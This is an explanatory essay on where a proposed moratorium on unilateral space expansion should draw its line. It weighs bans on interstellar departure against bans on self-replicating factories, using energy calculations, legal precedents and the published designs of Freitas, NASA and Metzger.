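# Where to draw the line between permitted space industry and prohibited unilateral cosmic expansion

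## What an expansion moratorium would restrict, and why

An expansion moratorium would temporarily ban unilateral expansion into space, in which one country or company takes or settles space resources without the agreement of others and at a scale that affects everyone. No such moratorium exists. The United States, the leading spacefaring country, is permissive toward private companies that want to extract resources in space. *Governing Outer Space* (Sandler, 2025) argues that activity there is already outpacing its rules, which still rest mainly on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

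The case for restricting expansion early comes mainly from the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests delaying the start of large-scale extraction or settlement. He raises this now because he expects AI to take over most research and compress decades of technological progress into a few years, which would bring large space industries much closer than governments assume. He writes that the relevant parties do not discuss the matter seriously, presumably because they think very rapid expansion is vanishingly unlikely within 10 to 30 years. He also thinks the world will probably choose not to delay.

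The idea is still at the research stage. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* lists space governance among the subjects the organisation is actively working on. Sympathetic writers are cautious about it. When the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, it moved most of the space material out of the main text. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), it did so because the team worried that policymakers in Washington would balk at auctions of galaxies.

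MacAskill leaves the form of a restriction open. It could be a ban on owning or using certain types or quantities of space resources, a requirement to get multilateral approval first, or just a widespread norm. It could take effect only after some trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. It could cover objects in orbit, resources elsewhere in the solar system, or only resources beyond it. The effect would depend largely on these choices. For example, a rule confined to other stars would leave every planet and asteroid around the Sun open to whoever took it first, and a rule on objects in orbit would apply to ordinary communications satellites.

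The ban is temporary because its proponents do not claim to know how space should be shared out. In his essay, MacAskill recommends expiry dates wherever nobody yet has the wisdom to settle a question, and cites Intelsat, the US-led international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The provisional start helped to win over countries other than the United States. In a short story on the website of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the whole world takes the same approach to the cosmos, debating what to do with it before any settlement begins.

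### Resources inside the solar system

One of MacAskill's two reasons for acting early is that nobody yet owns the solar system's resources, so a country or company with a temporary technological lead could seize enough of them to make its superiority permanent. According to MacAskill's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, this could give one actor more power than the rest of the world combined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world.

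Self-replicating industry and Dyson swarms extend the concern beyond mining rights. Self-replicating industry consists of machines that can build more of themselves from local material with little or no outside supply. An actor that landed such machines on an asteroid could have them build the rest of its factories there, instead of launching those factories from Earth. A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun, and a partial swarm captures only a fraction of the Sun's output. Jordan Stone's *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a swarm as just solar panels, which a space economy would tend to accumulate anyway. Stone worries about a feedback loop in which mined asteroids supply the material for collectors and the collectors power more mining. How quickly this loop could run is a separate but important question.

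Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, adds that the leader could come to dominate everyone else without taking military action or making anyone poorer in absolute terms. This matters for drafting a ban because existing rules against aggression or damage would offer little help to countries that had been neither attacked nor made poorer.

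The same paper's historical parallel is Russia, which grew from a modest regional tsardom in the mid-1500s to an empire with fifty times the territory by 1900, partly through better military technology. The modern state still draws much of its power from that land. This is good evidence that a state can keep seized territory after losing the advantage that won it, even through several changes of regime. It is weaker evidence that expansion leads to dominance, since Russia at its largest was never more powerful than the rest of the world combined. The argument for dominance has to depend on how much more there is to take in space.

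### How much power is available, and where

Energy is the simplest common measure. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts.

Earth's share of sunlight follows from geometry. The Sun emits 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts, and by the time the light reaches Earth it has spread over a sphere whose radius *d* is the distance from the Sun, 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres according to UNLV's *solar constant*. Earth blocks a disc of that sphere with radius *R*, about 6.371 × 10⁶ metres. The fraction it intercepts is therefore

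πR² ÷ 4πd² = R² ÷ 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in 2.2 billion, which comes to 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. The measured intensity of sunlight above the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts per square metre according to NASA Earth Observatory, gives the same answer when multiplied by the area of Earth's disc. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* prints "two-billionths" for this fraction. That is a slip for one two-billionth, and taken literally it would make Earth's share more than four times too large.)

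| Source of power | Watts | Compared with sunlight striking Earth | Compared with human energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's energy use, 2025 | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.01% | 1 |
| Sunlight striking the Moon | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 7% | about 700 times |
| Sunlight striking Mars | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 12% | about 1,000 times |
| Sunlight striking Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 | about 9,000 times |
| 0.1% of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²³ | 2.2 million times | about 20 billion times |
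| All of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 billion times | about 20 trillion times |

According to Stone's post, 0.1% of a Dyson swarm would provide 700 million times more energy than Earth. The correct figure is about 2 million if "Earth" means the sunlight that reaches the planet, or about 20 billion if it means the energy people use.

The important gap is between the fourth row and the fifth. The Moon and Mars together receive only about a fifth of the sunlight that Earth does, so an industry that covered both with solar panels would still collect less than Earth receives, however advanced its machines. Free-flying collectors have no such limit, because their owner can keep adding more. To match all the sunlight striking Earth, collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun would need the area of Earth's disc, about 128 million square kilometres. At a tenth of that distance, sunlight is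 a hundred times stronger, so 1.3 million square kilometres would be enough, roughly the area of Peru.

Nuclear power could let industry on a planet use more power than sunlight provides, but not much more, because the planet must still radiate away the heat that industry produces. MacAskill and Moorhouse's Forethought paper estimates that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. An uninhabited world could run hotter, but its industry still couldn't use millions of times more power. A lunar base would still be relevant to a moratorium because, even if it could never collect much power itself, it could manufacture solar collectors and send them into orbit around the Sun.

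The same figures are also a reason not to put too much weight on space. Humanity uses about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so an economy could grow several thousand-fold without leaving the planet. One commenter on Stone's post guesses that growth on Earth alone would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. Stone accepts that space governance matters much less if the contest is decided on Earth. A moratorium on expansion is useful only if several actors with comparable power still exist when large-scale space industry becomes possible.

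### The first allocation of other stars

MacAskill's other reason concerns everything outside the solar system, which holds almost all the resources anyone could ever use. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that about 10 billion galaxies are reachable, each with around 100 billion stars. Nobody would need to send people to reach them. A seed probe is an interstellar craft that carries the machinery and information to start an industry at its destination. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that one might carry a general AI and microscopic general-purpose robots, which would build an industrial base, including a radio telescope array to receive further instructions from home.

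Sending a probe to every reachable galaxy would take little energy compared with the Sun's output. At 99% of the speed of light, each kilogram of probe carries about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules. Ten billion one-kilogram probes, one for each reachable galaxy, would need about 14 seconds of the Sun's total output, which agrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of less than a minute. This minimum assumes perfect efficiency and no energy for braking. On the same assumptions, collecting enough energy from all the sunlight striking Earth would take about a thousand years. Mass settlement of other galaxies would therefore more or less require a partial Dyson swarm. A single one-kilogram probe would not, because its minimum energy equals about eight hours of humanity's present energy use.

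The first claims would last if star systems are defence-dominant, meaning that holding one takes far fewer resources than seizing it. Whoever arrives first could then stay indefinitely, and MacAskill points out that this holds under almost any method of sharing out star systems. "Finders keepers" would let the most powerful actors at the moment of departure keep their power, and an auction would favour whoever is rich at the time. Owners might trade star systems later, but what they had to trade would depend on the first allocation.

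*carving up the future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a precedent. Columbus returned from the Americas in March 1493, and within 15 months Spain and Portugal had agreed on a line dividing the non-Christian world between them. They had no maps and did not know that he had found a new continent, but their agreement is why Brazilians speak Portuguese.

The assumption that stars would favour defence is not very secure. MacAskill concedes that earlier periods of defence-dominance ended, as castles and trenches gave way to new means of attack, and the claim that stars would be different is a conjecture about technology nobody has built. A permanent first allocation could also be avoided without a complete halt. *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, a reply to the AI Futures Project's scenario, objects to any scheme in which wealth at the moment AI matures turns into lasting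 ownership of galaxies. It proposes allocating the nearest thousand light-years now and leaving each later shell to some future civic process. Someone would still have to stop probes from claiming the outer shells early, so the plan includes a moratorium on most of the cosmos.

The two reasons support drawing the line in different places. Worry about the first allocation of other stars leads naturally to a rule on departures from the solar system. But an actor could build a swarm of any size around the Sun without launching any interstellar craft, so worry about one actor outgrowing the rest leads to a rule on industry there.

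### Four tests for a line

A moratorium should restrict the dangerous projects, which, based on the figures above, are seed probes and very large free-flying industry, whatever purpose their owners declare. It should also restrict machines that could grow into such an industry, even when the first shipment is small.

A moratorium should also spare ordinary projects, which is hard because they use the same resources as the projects it would prohibit. NASA's Parker Solar Probe already orbits the Sun and runs on sunlight. Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx collected material from asteroids, and the companies Karman+ and AstroForge have each raised money to mine them, which US law allows. A ban on solar power in orbit around the Sun, or on taking asteroid material, would outlaw activities that almost nobody considers a threat. Such a broad ban will do more harm as launches get cheaper. 80,000 Hours' *Space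 governance* reports that launch costs fell from roughly $50,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle to less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and SpaceX is aiming for about $10.

Breaches must be visible before the harm is done. Punishment afterwards is a poor deterrent if the offender has become the strongest power in the solar system, and it is hopeless between galaxies. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that neighbouring galaxies might take millions of years even to learn of an attack. It proposes that every departing probe carry a supervising AI to prevent violations as they arise, and accepts that this may mean holding probes back until people have settled the rules. Within the solar system, Stone suggests that an actor could pass off the start of a swarm as asteroid mining, since collectors a few millimetres thick and turned edge-on would be almost invisible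 to telescopes on Earth. He gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and then only briefly. Another commenter doubts even that, because developing the technology would take a research effort larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide.

Finally, the line should be hard to evade. An actor can evade a rule without hiding anything, by following its wording while defeating its purpose. If the rule limits what each company may take, one owner could set up twenty companies. MacAskill's possible trigger, a space economy worth 1% of Earth's, has a subtler weakness. A self-replicating industry that makes its own parts and uses its own power sells almost nothing, so its recorded output could stay tiny while its capacity became enormous.

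## Forbidding only departure from the solar system

The narrowest proposed restriction would apply only to voyages out of the solar system. Two Forethought publications briefly suggest it. MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper suggests that international agreements should permit such voyages only with a high degree of international consensus. MacAskill's later essay suggests including a similar condition in any new space law, domestic or international, and extending it to claims of ownership over resources around other stars. As an alternative, he suggests allowing such travel only if its purpose is verified to be scientific.

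A few hostile governments could hold up a harmless telescope under a consensus rule, while the scientific rule would let one country send whatever it liked once the verifiers were satisfied. The suggestions don't specify how many countries make a consensus or who would do the verifying.

### The case for drawing the line here

MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimates of the number of reachable galaxies and the stars in each imply about 10²¹ reachable stars. A ban on leaving the solar system would cover all of them except the Sun, and it would cost today's space companies almost nothing, since no company earns money from other stars.

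A ban on departure alone would also cover the step that is hardest to undo. A radio signal will always catch up with a probe, but the probe will respond only if it was designed to accept commands, and few could carry the fuel to turn round. The faster a probe travels, the harder it is to stop. At 99% of light speed, no other craft could realistically overtake it. At 10%, it would take 42 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun at 4.24 light-years. A pursuer at half the speed of light would need eight and a half years, so it could leave 33 years later and still arrive first. The world could therefore remedy a breach by a slow probe, provided that someone noticed it and had built the faster craft.

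After arrival, the outcome depends on whether star systems are defence-dominant. An episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast on war in space gives one reason to think so. A laser beam arrives without warning, because no signal can outrun it, but it can't change course. An attacker in the Andromeda galaxy sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. Stars move predictably enough to hit, but anything that manoeuvres will be somewhere else. Even the distance between neighbouring stars helps the defender. An attacker 4.24 light-years away aims with information that will be eight and a half years old when the beam arrives. If a habitat changed its speed by one metre per second at the start of that period, it would be about 270,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected, or more than twenty times Earth's diameter.

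Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out that invaders have a different problem, because they must slow down when they arrive. They can use their home galaxy's infrastructure to accelerate, but they can't assume their destination will have any to slow them down, so they must carry braking fuel and spend energy accelerating that fuel too.

Both arguments favour defenders that are small and mobile. A planet can't dodge, and a very large solar collector might be too unwieldy to move in time, so staying safe could mean giving up the most efficient structures. Missiles meant only to destroy also don't need to brake. Stone first argued that attackers would win at the limits of technology, but later came to think that physics favours defence. Capturing a settled system looks much harder than wrecking one. Capture is the relevant case for a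 moratorium, because latecomers who could only wreck the first settlers' systems still couldn't share in them.

MacAskill thinks a departure clause could be adopted without much pushback. In a March 2025 paper, he and Moorhouse suggested that negotiators might not object to it because so few of them are paying attention to the subject. They expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027 and noted that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years, so a clause added now could still be in force when interstellar launches become practical.

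Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, is less hopeful about treaties. His working hypothesis is that no new space treaty will attract enough spacefaring states to become relevant as international law. His main example is the 1979 Moon Agreement, which has seventeen parties, none of which can launch its own spacecraft. But he attributes that failure largely to the agreement's demand that countries share the benefits of lunar resources, and a departure clause would require no such sharing.

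The clause could also begin in national law. According to Haqq-Misra, the Outer Space Treaty already applies in interstellar space, and it obliges governments to authorise and supervise their own companies' missions. The United States could therefore make the clause a condition of the permissions it already grants. The bigger weakness is that governments give up little by agreeing while none of them can send a seed probe out of the solar system. A government that later gained that ability could withdraw from the treaty or ignore it.

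### What the delay would be for

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), has popularised the idea of a "long reflection". The Forethought essay describes this as a state with low existential risk and low urgency, in which people are free and able to work out what to do with most of the resources they will ever have. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a delay would let people consult much more capable AI before settlement begins. A ban on departures suits this plan better than a ban on all space industry, because people could become enormously richer within the solar system while they reflected.

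A period of reflection that is meant to be temporary may never end. In Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that our descendants will have a strong world government that manages economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Independent colonies would threaten this control, since each could set its own rules and then compete with home, and they would also lower the status of the people in charge. Hanson therefore expects the authorities to be tempted to ban interstellar colonies beyond some manageable limit, with no obvious date for lifting the ban.

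He also doubts that they could enforce it forever. A single group that escapes and keeps expanding can undo every earlier interception. That makes a short moratorium with a fixed expiry date easier to defend than an open-ended one. People who want to leave would have a date to wait for, and enforcers would have to stop every departure for decades instead of millennia.

### Whether independent star systems endanger each other

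Stone has a reason for delay that has nothing to do with ownership. He worries about catastrophes that could spread across a galaxy. One candidate is vacuum decay, a hypothetical shift of empty space to a lower energy state, which would destroy everything inside a bubble expanding at the speed of light. If each independent star system has a probability *p* of causing such a catastrophe in a given century, then the probability that at least one of *N* systems does so is

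1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose *p* is one in a million. A single system would probably go tens of millions of years without causing a catastrophe, while a million systems would together have a 63% chance each century of causing at least one. Stone concludes that interstellar travel should wait until people know how to govern it.

Settlements also protect each other, and Ord has sketched a model that includes both effects. Each century, every world has a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys only itself, and a one-in-a-million chance of starting one that destroys them all. Civilisation survives the local disasters unless they strike every world in the same century. The total risk per century is about 10% with one world and about 1% with two. It is lowest at around six worlds, after which each new world adds more danger than protection. Ord chose these numbers for illustration, but six worlds could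 fit inside the solar system, so wanting backups is a weak reason to leave early unless the danger could destroy everything around the Sun at once.

There are several replies to Stone:

- **The catastrophes may be impossible.** Stone himself puts the chance that they are real, and could destroy a galactic civilisation, at between 20% and 70% depending on the day. Even if physics permits vacuum decay, no technology may be able to trigger it.
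- **Star systems may not be independent.** The formula assumes that each one makes a separate decision. If they all ran similar AI systems, or came to agree about ethics, a million of them might be hardly more dangerous than one. Stone accepts this as one of the strongest reasons to be less alarmed.
- **Settlers could take law enforcement with them.** This is the purpose of Forethought's "nightwatchman", the supervising AI that every departing probe would carry. It would keep overwhelming power in the new system, check how people there used computing and other resources, and stop any further probe from leaving without a copy of itself.

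The nightwatchman could make a bad set of rules permanent, and a fault common to every copy would threaten every settlement at once. Varying the designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one is defective. The nightwatchman's proposers write that they would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only a narrow code.

A departure ban wouldn't remove the danger either. If starting vacuum decay took a star's worth of energy, a large enough industry around the Sun could supply it. Stone's argument is more useful for deciding when to lift a ban. It suggests waiting until physicists know whether such catastrophes are possible or engineers can build a supervisor that people have good reason to trust, and research could settle both.

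### What counts as leaving

An object leaves the solar system for good if it moves faster than the Sun's escape speed at its current distance *r*:

*v* = √(2*GM* ÷ *r*)

Here *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the Sun's mass. At Earth's distance from the Sun, the threshold is about 42 kilometres per second. Earth already orbits at about 30, so a craft launched in the same direction needs only about 12 more once it is clear of Earth's gravity. The threshold decreases with distance from the Sun, to 7.7 kilometres per second at Neptune.

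Pioneer 10 and 11, Voyager 1 and 2 and New Horizons are all on paths out of the solar system, as is the spent rocket stage that launched New Horizons. Haqq-Misra notes that space agencies intended all five craft to explore objects in the solar system, so their departure was a by-product. Launch speed is a poor legal test, because only New Horizons left Earth fast enough to escape the Sun unaided, while the other four gained the necessary speed from planetary flybys. A better test would be whether an object's path, including any planned flybys, takes it permanently out of the Sun's gravity. Lawyers would then not have to decide where the solar system ends.

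A test based only on trajectory would still prohibit too much. Voyager 1 is leaving the solar system, but at its speed of about 17 kilometres per second it would need roughly 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star, and it couldn't build anything there. A usable rule has to consider what the craft carries and what it is for.

| | Flyby probe | Seed probe | Base near Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
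| Escapes the Sun's gravity? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can stop at another star and build? | No | Yes | No |
| Trajectory test alone | Needs consent | Needs consent | Allowed |
| Trajectory test, with an exemption for science | Exempt | Exempt if its owner presents it convincingly as an observatory | Allowed |
| Trajectory test, with an exemption for craft that can't stop or build | Exempt | Needs consent | Allowed |

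Breakthrough Starshot, a proposal for the first kind of craft, would use a laser to push hundreds or thousands of tiny probes towards the star system Alpha Centauri. At 10% of light speed, a probe would cross a region as wide as Earth's orbit in under three hours. It could not settle the system because it would have no way to stop.

An exemption for science fails in the case of the seed probe. Forethought's example would build a radio telescope array, so its owner could truthfully call it an observatory and decide later what else it should build. Haqq-Misra observes that scientific justifications already help states extend their sovereignty into space while complying with the Outer Space Treaty.

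Inspecting the payload would be more reliable than judging its purpose. Braking equipment is particularly useful to look for, because a craft that can't slow down can't settle anything, and the equipment may be harder to disguise than a small general-purpose robot. Inspectors would also have to check that the craft couldn't release a smaller one that could stop. No international body carries out such inspections today. Haqq-Misra reports that the Committee on Space Research, which sets the non-binding standards for avoiding contamination of other worlds, has no specific requirements for interstellar missions.

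This line permits the base near Neptune, however large it grows, because the base never leaves the solar system. Its owner could legally assemble a seed probe there, up to the moment of launch. An object orbiting at Neptune's distance needs only about 2.2 kilometres per second more to escape the Sun. News of the launch would take around four hours to reach Earth, and inspectors would take years to arrive with present spacecraft (New Horizons took nine and a half years to reach Pluto). Enforcing the rule would therefore require either inspectors who live at distant bases or limits on what people may build there, which would go well beyond a ban on departure.

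### How much energy a departure takes

If interstellar launches needed a Dyson swarm, the world could prevent them by limiting industry around the Sun. For slow probes, they don't. The minimum energy to bring a mass *m* to speed *v* is

*E* = (γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1 ÷ √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

and *c* is the speed of light. At 99% of light speed, γ is about 7.1. At 10% it is only 1.005, and the energy needed falls by a factor of about 1,200.

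| Speed, as a share of light speed | Time to the nearest star | Minimum energy per kilogram | Humanity's energy use for | Output of a one-gigawatt power station for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 424 years | 4.5 × 10¹² J | a quarter of a second | 75 minutes |
| 10% | 42 years | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ J | 24 seconds | 5 days |
| 50% | 8.5 years | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ J | 12 minutes | 5 months |
| 99% | 4.3 years | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ J | 8 hours | 17 years |

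Real launches would need far more energy. Suppose a laser on or near Earth pushes a perfectly reflecting sail. In reaching 10% of light speed, the craft gains only about a tenth of the energy in the light that hits it, and the reflected light carries away the rest. If the laser also wastes half its electricity and half the beam misses the sail, the energy needed to launch one kilogram rises from 24 seconds of humanity's energy use to about 17 minutes.

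The laser must deliver that energy quickly, before the craft gets too far away to hit. Completing the push in a day would take about 220 gigawatts of electricity. By the end, the craft would be nearly as far away as Saturn, and keeping the beam on a sail 100 metres wide would require optics about 30 kilometres across. Nobody has built anything like this laser system, and it would be hard to hide, but it would be minute compared with even 0.1% of a Dyson swarm.

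Braking adds to the energy needed. If a craft stops by firing a rocket, each kilogram that arrives requires e^(*v*/*u*) kilograms at launch, where *v* is the craft's speed before braking and *u* is the speed of the exhaust. With an exhaust at 1% of light speed, far faster than any existing rocket's, stopping from 10% of light speed means launching 22,000 kilograms for every kilogram delivered, and the minimum launch energy rises to about six days of humanity's energy use. At 5% of light speed, the ratio is only 148 to one and the minimum is 15 minutes of that use, but the journey to Proxima Centauri takes 85 years instead of 42. With the same laser losses as before, the 15 minutes becomes about 20 hours.

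Rockets are close to useless for stopping from 99% of light speed. Even with exhaust leaving at the speed of light, the physical maximum, a craft would need 14 kilograms at launch for each kilogram delivered. A magnetic sail, which would slow a craft by dragging against the thin gas between the stars, might avoid much of this extra mass at any speed, but nobody has flown one on an interstellar craft.

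The payload's mass is the least certain number, because nobody knows whether a working seed could be as light as one kilogram. A one-tonne seed would need a little over two years of humanity's present energy use instead of 20 hours. That is out of reach today, but it equals only about two hours of the sunlight that strikes Earth. An industry many times larger than today's could supply that energy without putting any collectors in orbit around the Sun.

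A cap on solar collectors would therefore restrict launches to billions of galaxies, such as those Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg analysed in a 2013 paper. It might also stop a swarm's owner from blocking everyone else's departures. But it would not stop an actor from sending a few slow seeds to nearby stars and letting each one build the industry to launch more. That actor could meet its energy needs, but would find it harder to make a factory light enough to launch and complete enough to start an industry without supplies from home.

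## Forbidding machines that build copies of themselves

A seed probe is dangerous because of the factory it carries, and that factory could grow as well on an asteroid as around another star. A different rule would prohibit self-replicating machines anywhere in space without restricting other space industry. Inspectors would not need to know where a craft was going, and the rule would apply to the base near Neptune as soon as it began to copy itself.

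### Sagan and Newman against Tipler

The view that a sensible civilisation would refuse to build self-copying machines comes from an argument about extraterrestrials. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that an advanced civilisation would explore the Galaxy with probes that copied themselves at each star they reached. Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes* quotes his description of the required machine, a universal constructor that can make any device, including itself, from the right materials and instructions. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) cites estimates that such probes would fill the Galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years, a small part of its age. Since no probes are here, Tipler concluded that intelligent extraterrestrials do not exist.

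Carl Sagan and William Newman answered him in 1983 in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) summarises their argument that the probes would endanger their makers and any species they met, so a civilisation able to build them would decide not to. Ellery's *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) reports their estimate that unchecked probes would consume the Galaxy within 150 generations, or about a million years, and that the resulting 10⁴⁷ machines would then cannibalise each other.

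The Galaxy doesn't contain enough matter for 10⁴⁷ large machines. Its mass is roughly 10⁴² kilograms, so each probe would weigh about ten milligrams. Bigger probes would run out of material after fewer generations. The assumed replication rate is more open to dispute, because Sagan and Newman chose a much higher one than Tipler had.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had made a similar argument a year earlier in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a collection of readers' letters. He wrote that no template copies perfectly and that cosmic rays would steadily alter the machines' instructions. The machines might then compete with their makers for raw materials, or even come home and attack them. Benford thought a wise society, if it launched such machines at all, would keep them within perhaps a few hundred parsecs (roughly a thousand light-years) of home.

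Tipler conceded the danger of mutation in his original paper, but he thought engineers could design the machines so that any faulty copy would not work at all. Wiley supports him by comparing the machines' replication to cell division. Exploring the whole Galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, one for each star. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. The comparison assumes that machines would copy themselves at least as reliably as cells do, which nobody can yet test. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, studied one possible safeguard, a counter that stops a line of machines after a fixed number of generations, much as the shortening ends of chromosomes limit cell division. He found that such counters are vulnerable to cancer-like runaway growth.

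These arguments concern accidents. Wiley sets aside the deliberate release of runaway machines because neither side had it in mind. But deliberate growth is the main worry for a moratorium, and perfect copying makes it worse. A country whose replicators never mutated and always obeyed could outgrow everyone else more easily than one whose machines kept breaking down. Tipler's answer therefore weakens Sagan and Newman's reason for a ban but does not address the concern that one actor could become dominant.

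### How a replicating factory works

The engineer Robert Freitas published an early detailed design in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980). He started from Project Daedalus, a study of an uncrewed fusion-powered starship, and added the machinery the ship would need to build a copy of itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) lists the main parts.

Mining robots would dig ore on a moon of a Jupiter-like planet, while balloons collected fusion fuel from the planet's atmosphere. Chemical and metallurgical plants would refine the ore. Fabricator robots would turn the refined material into parts, warehouse robots would store them, and assembly robots would put them together. Other robots would inspect the results and make repairs. Power plants would supply 412 megawatts, and a central computer would run the site from a description of the whole system,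 with six redundant data stores to protect it.

Freitas's seed has a mass of 443 tonnes and doubles in 53.7 years. It would first grow into a much bigger factory, which would then build new probes, each with its own seed. A finished probe would weigh 107,000 tonnes without fuel, about as much as an oil supertanker.

### Closure, and why imported parts slow growth

A factory can copy itself without outside help only if it makes every part it contains, and closure measures how close it comes to doing so. Freitas and Merkle distinguish closure of matter, energy and information, since a factory that makes all its own parts might still depend on outside power or on instructions from Earth.

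Freitas co-edited a 1980 NASA design study for a self-replicating lunar factory. He and Merkle describe its three checks: whether the factory can make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. Designers would fill any gap by adding a machine. Because that machine would also need parts, it might create new gaps, so they would have to repeat the process until no gaps remained.

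Several early studies of space manufacturing found that 90% to 96% closure was attainable in particular applications, though not in factories that copied themselves. Engineers call the parts that must still be brought in "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that people must eat because their bodies can't make them. Microchips are the obvious candidate, since it is much easier to send a few ounces of chips than the many tonnes of equipment needed to make them.

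The effect on growth is easy to calculate. If a factory makes a share *C* of its new machinery by mass, and *I* tonnes of imported parts arrive each year, the most machinery it can add in a year is

*I* ÷ (1 − *C*)

At 96% closure, meaning that a factory can make 96% of the mass of its new machinery itself, 100 tonnes of imports a year allow 2,500 tonnes of new machinery. The factory can add that amount every year, but it can't keep doubling unless its imports double too. At 99.99% closure, the same 100 tonnes allow a million tonnes a year, and at 100%, imports no longer limit growth. The last fraction of a percent therefore matters more to a moratorium than the first 90%, and it consists largely of parts light enough to send in bulk.

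### How much an actor would have to send

The NASA study's lunar seed had a mass of about 100 tonnes and was meant to build the equivalent of itself in a year. If every copy did the same, the total mass would reach about 100,000 tonnes in ten years.

In 2013 Philip Metzger and colleagues at NASA modelled a more gradual approach in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*. Their industry starts with simple equipment that can't replicate and is operated from Earth. It makes more of its own parts with each generation until it needs no imports. In the cheapest case, 12 tonnes landed on the Moon over about 20 years grow into 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. With 41 tonnes of landed equipment and faster manufacturing, the total could reach 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. According to the paper, a few more decades without further investment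 could bring millions of times the industrial capacity of the United States.

| Design | Mass sent | Destination | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's probe, 1980 | 443 tonnes | Another star | Doubles in 54 years |
| NASA study, 1980 | 100 tonnes | The Moon | Doubles in about a year |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2013, cheapest case | 12 tonnes | The Moon | Reaches 156 tonnes in about 20 years |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2013, fast case | 41 tonnes | The Moon | Reaches 40,000 tonnes in about 20 years |

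Nobody has built these machines, and their calculated growth rates depend on how fast each team assumed they could manufacture. The estimates range from one year to 54 years, so they settle little about how fast such machines would grow. The masses are more informative. Even the heaviest lunar seed in the table would take only a handful of large rockets to deliver, so a rule based on launch tonnage would miss it.

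Sending such a seed to another star is much harder. Allowing for laser losses and a braking rocket, sending a one-tonne seed at 5% of light speed would take a little over two years of humanity's energy use. On the same assumptions, a 443-tonne seed would take about a thousand years' worth. An actor with a seed that heavy would probably have to build a large industry near home first, so a ban on replicators in the solar system would also delay its interstellar launches. A very light seed would weaken this argument. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, assumes a 10-kilogram seed but offers no design for it.

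Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has been trying to build the components of a self-replicating machine. By 2022 his group had 3D-printed electric motors, which almost any moving machine needs, but had not yet printed a working computing device. *To evolve or not to evolve*, a 2019 paper by Ellery and Gusz Eiben, describes how vacuum tubes and magnetic core memory could replace microchips. Magnetic core memory, which the Apollo guidance computer used, stores each bit in a small magnetic ring. Ellery has since argued that nuclear reactors could be made from lunar resources, and by 2025 he was calling self-replication a near-term capability.

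Printing a motor is much easier than building a factory that can mine the metal, make the motor and then make the printer. In *Practical Von Neumann Machines and the Fermi Paradox*, Jones (2017) complains that scholars generally ignore how hard self-replicating machines would be to design, build and operate. But much of that difficulty lies in design, robotics and control, where very capable AI would help most.

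### Writing a legal definition

A treaty could define a self-replicating factory by its closure, doubling time, the number of generations it produces or its dependence on an imported part. The table shows how each test applies to three kinds of factory when every factory is judged separately. Together, the first two kinds make everything they both need.

| Rule | Two factories that each build the other | One factory that keeps enlarging itself | A factory that copies itself but imports chips |
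|---|---|---|---|
| No factory may make 100% of its own parts | Escapes | Restricted | Escapes |
| No factory may make over 90% of its own parts by mass | Escapes | Restricted | Restricted |
| No factory may double its capacity too quickly | Escapes | Restricted | Restricted |
| No factory may produce more than a set number of generations of copies | Escapes | Escapes | Restricted |
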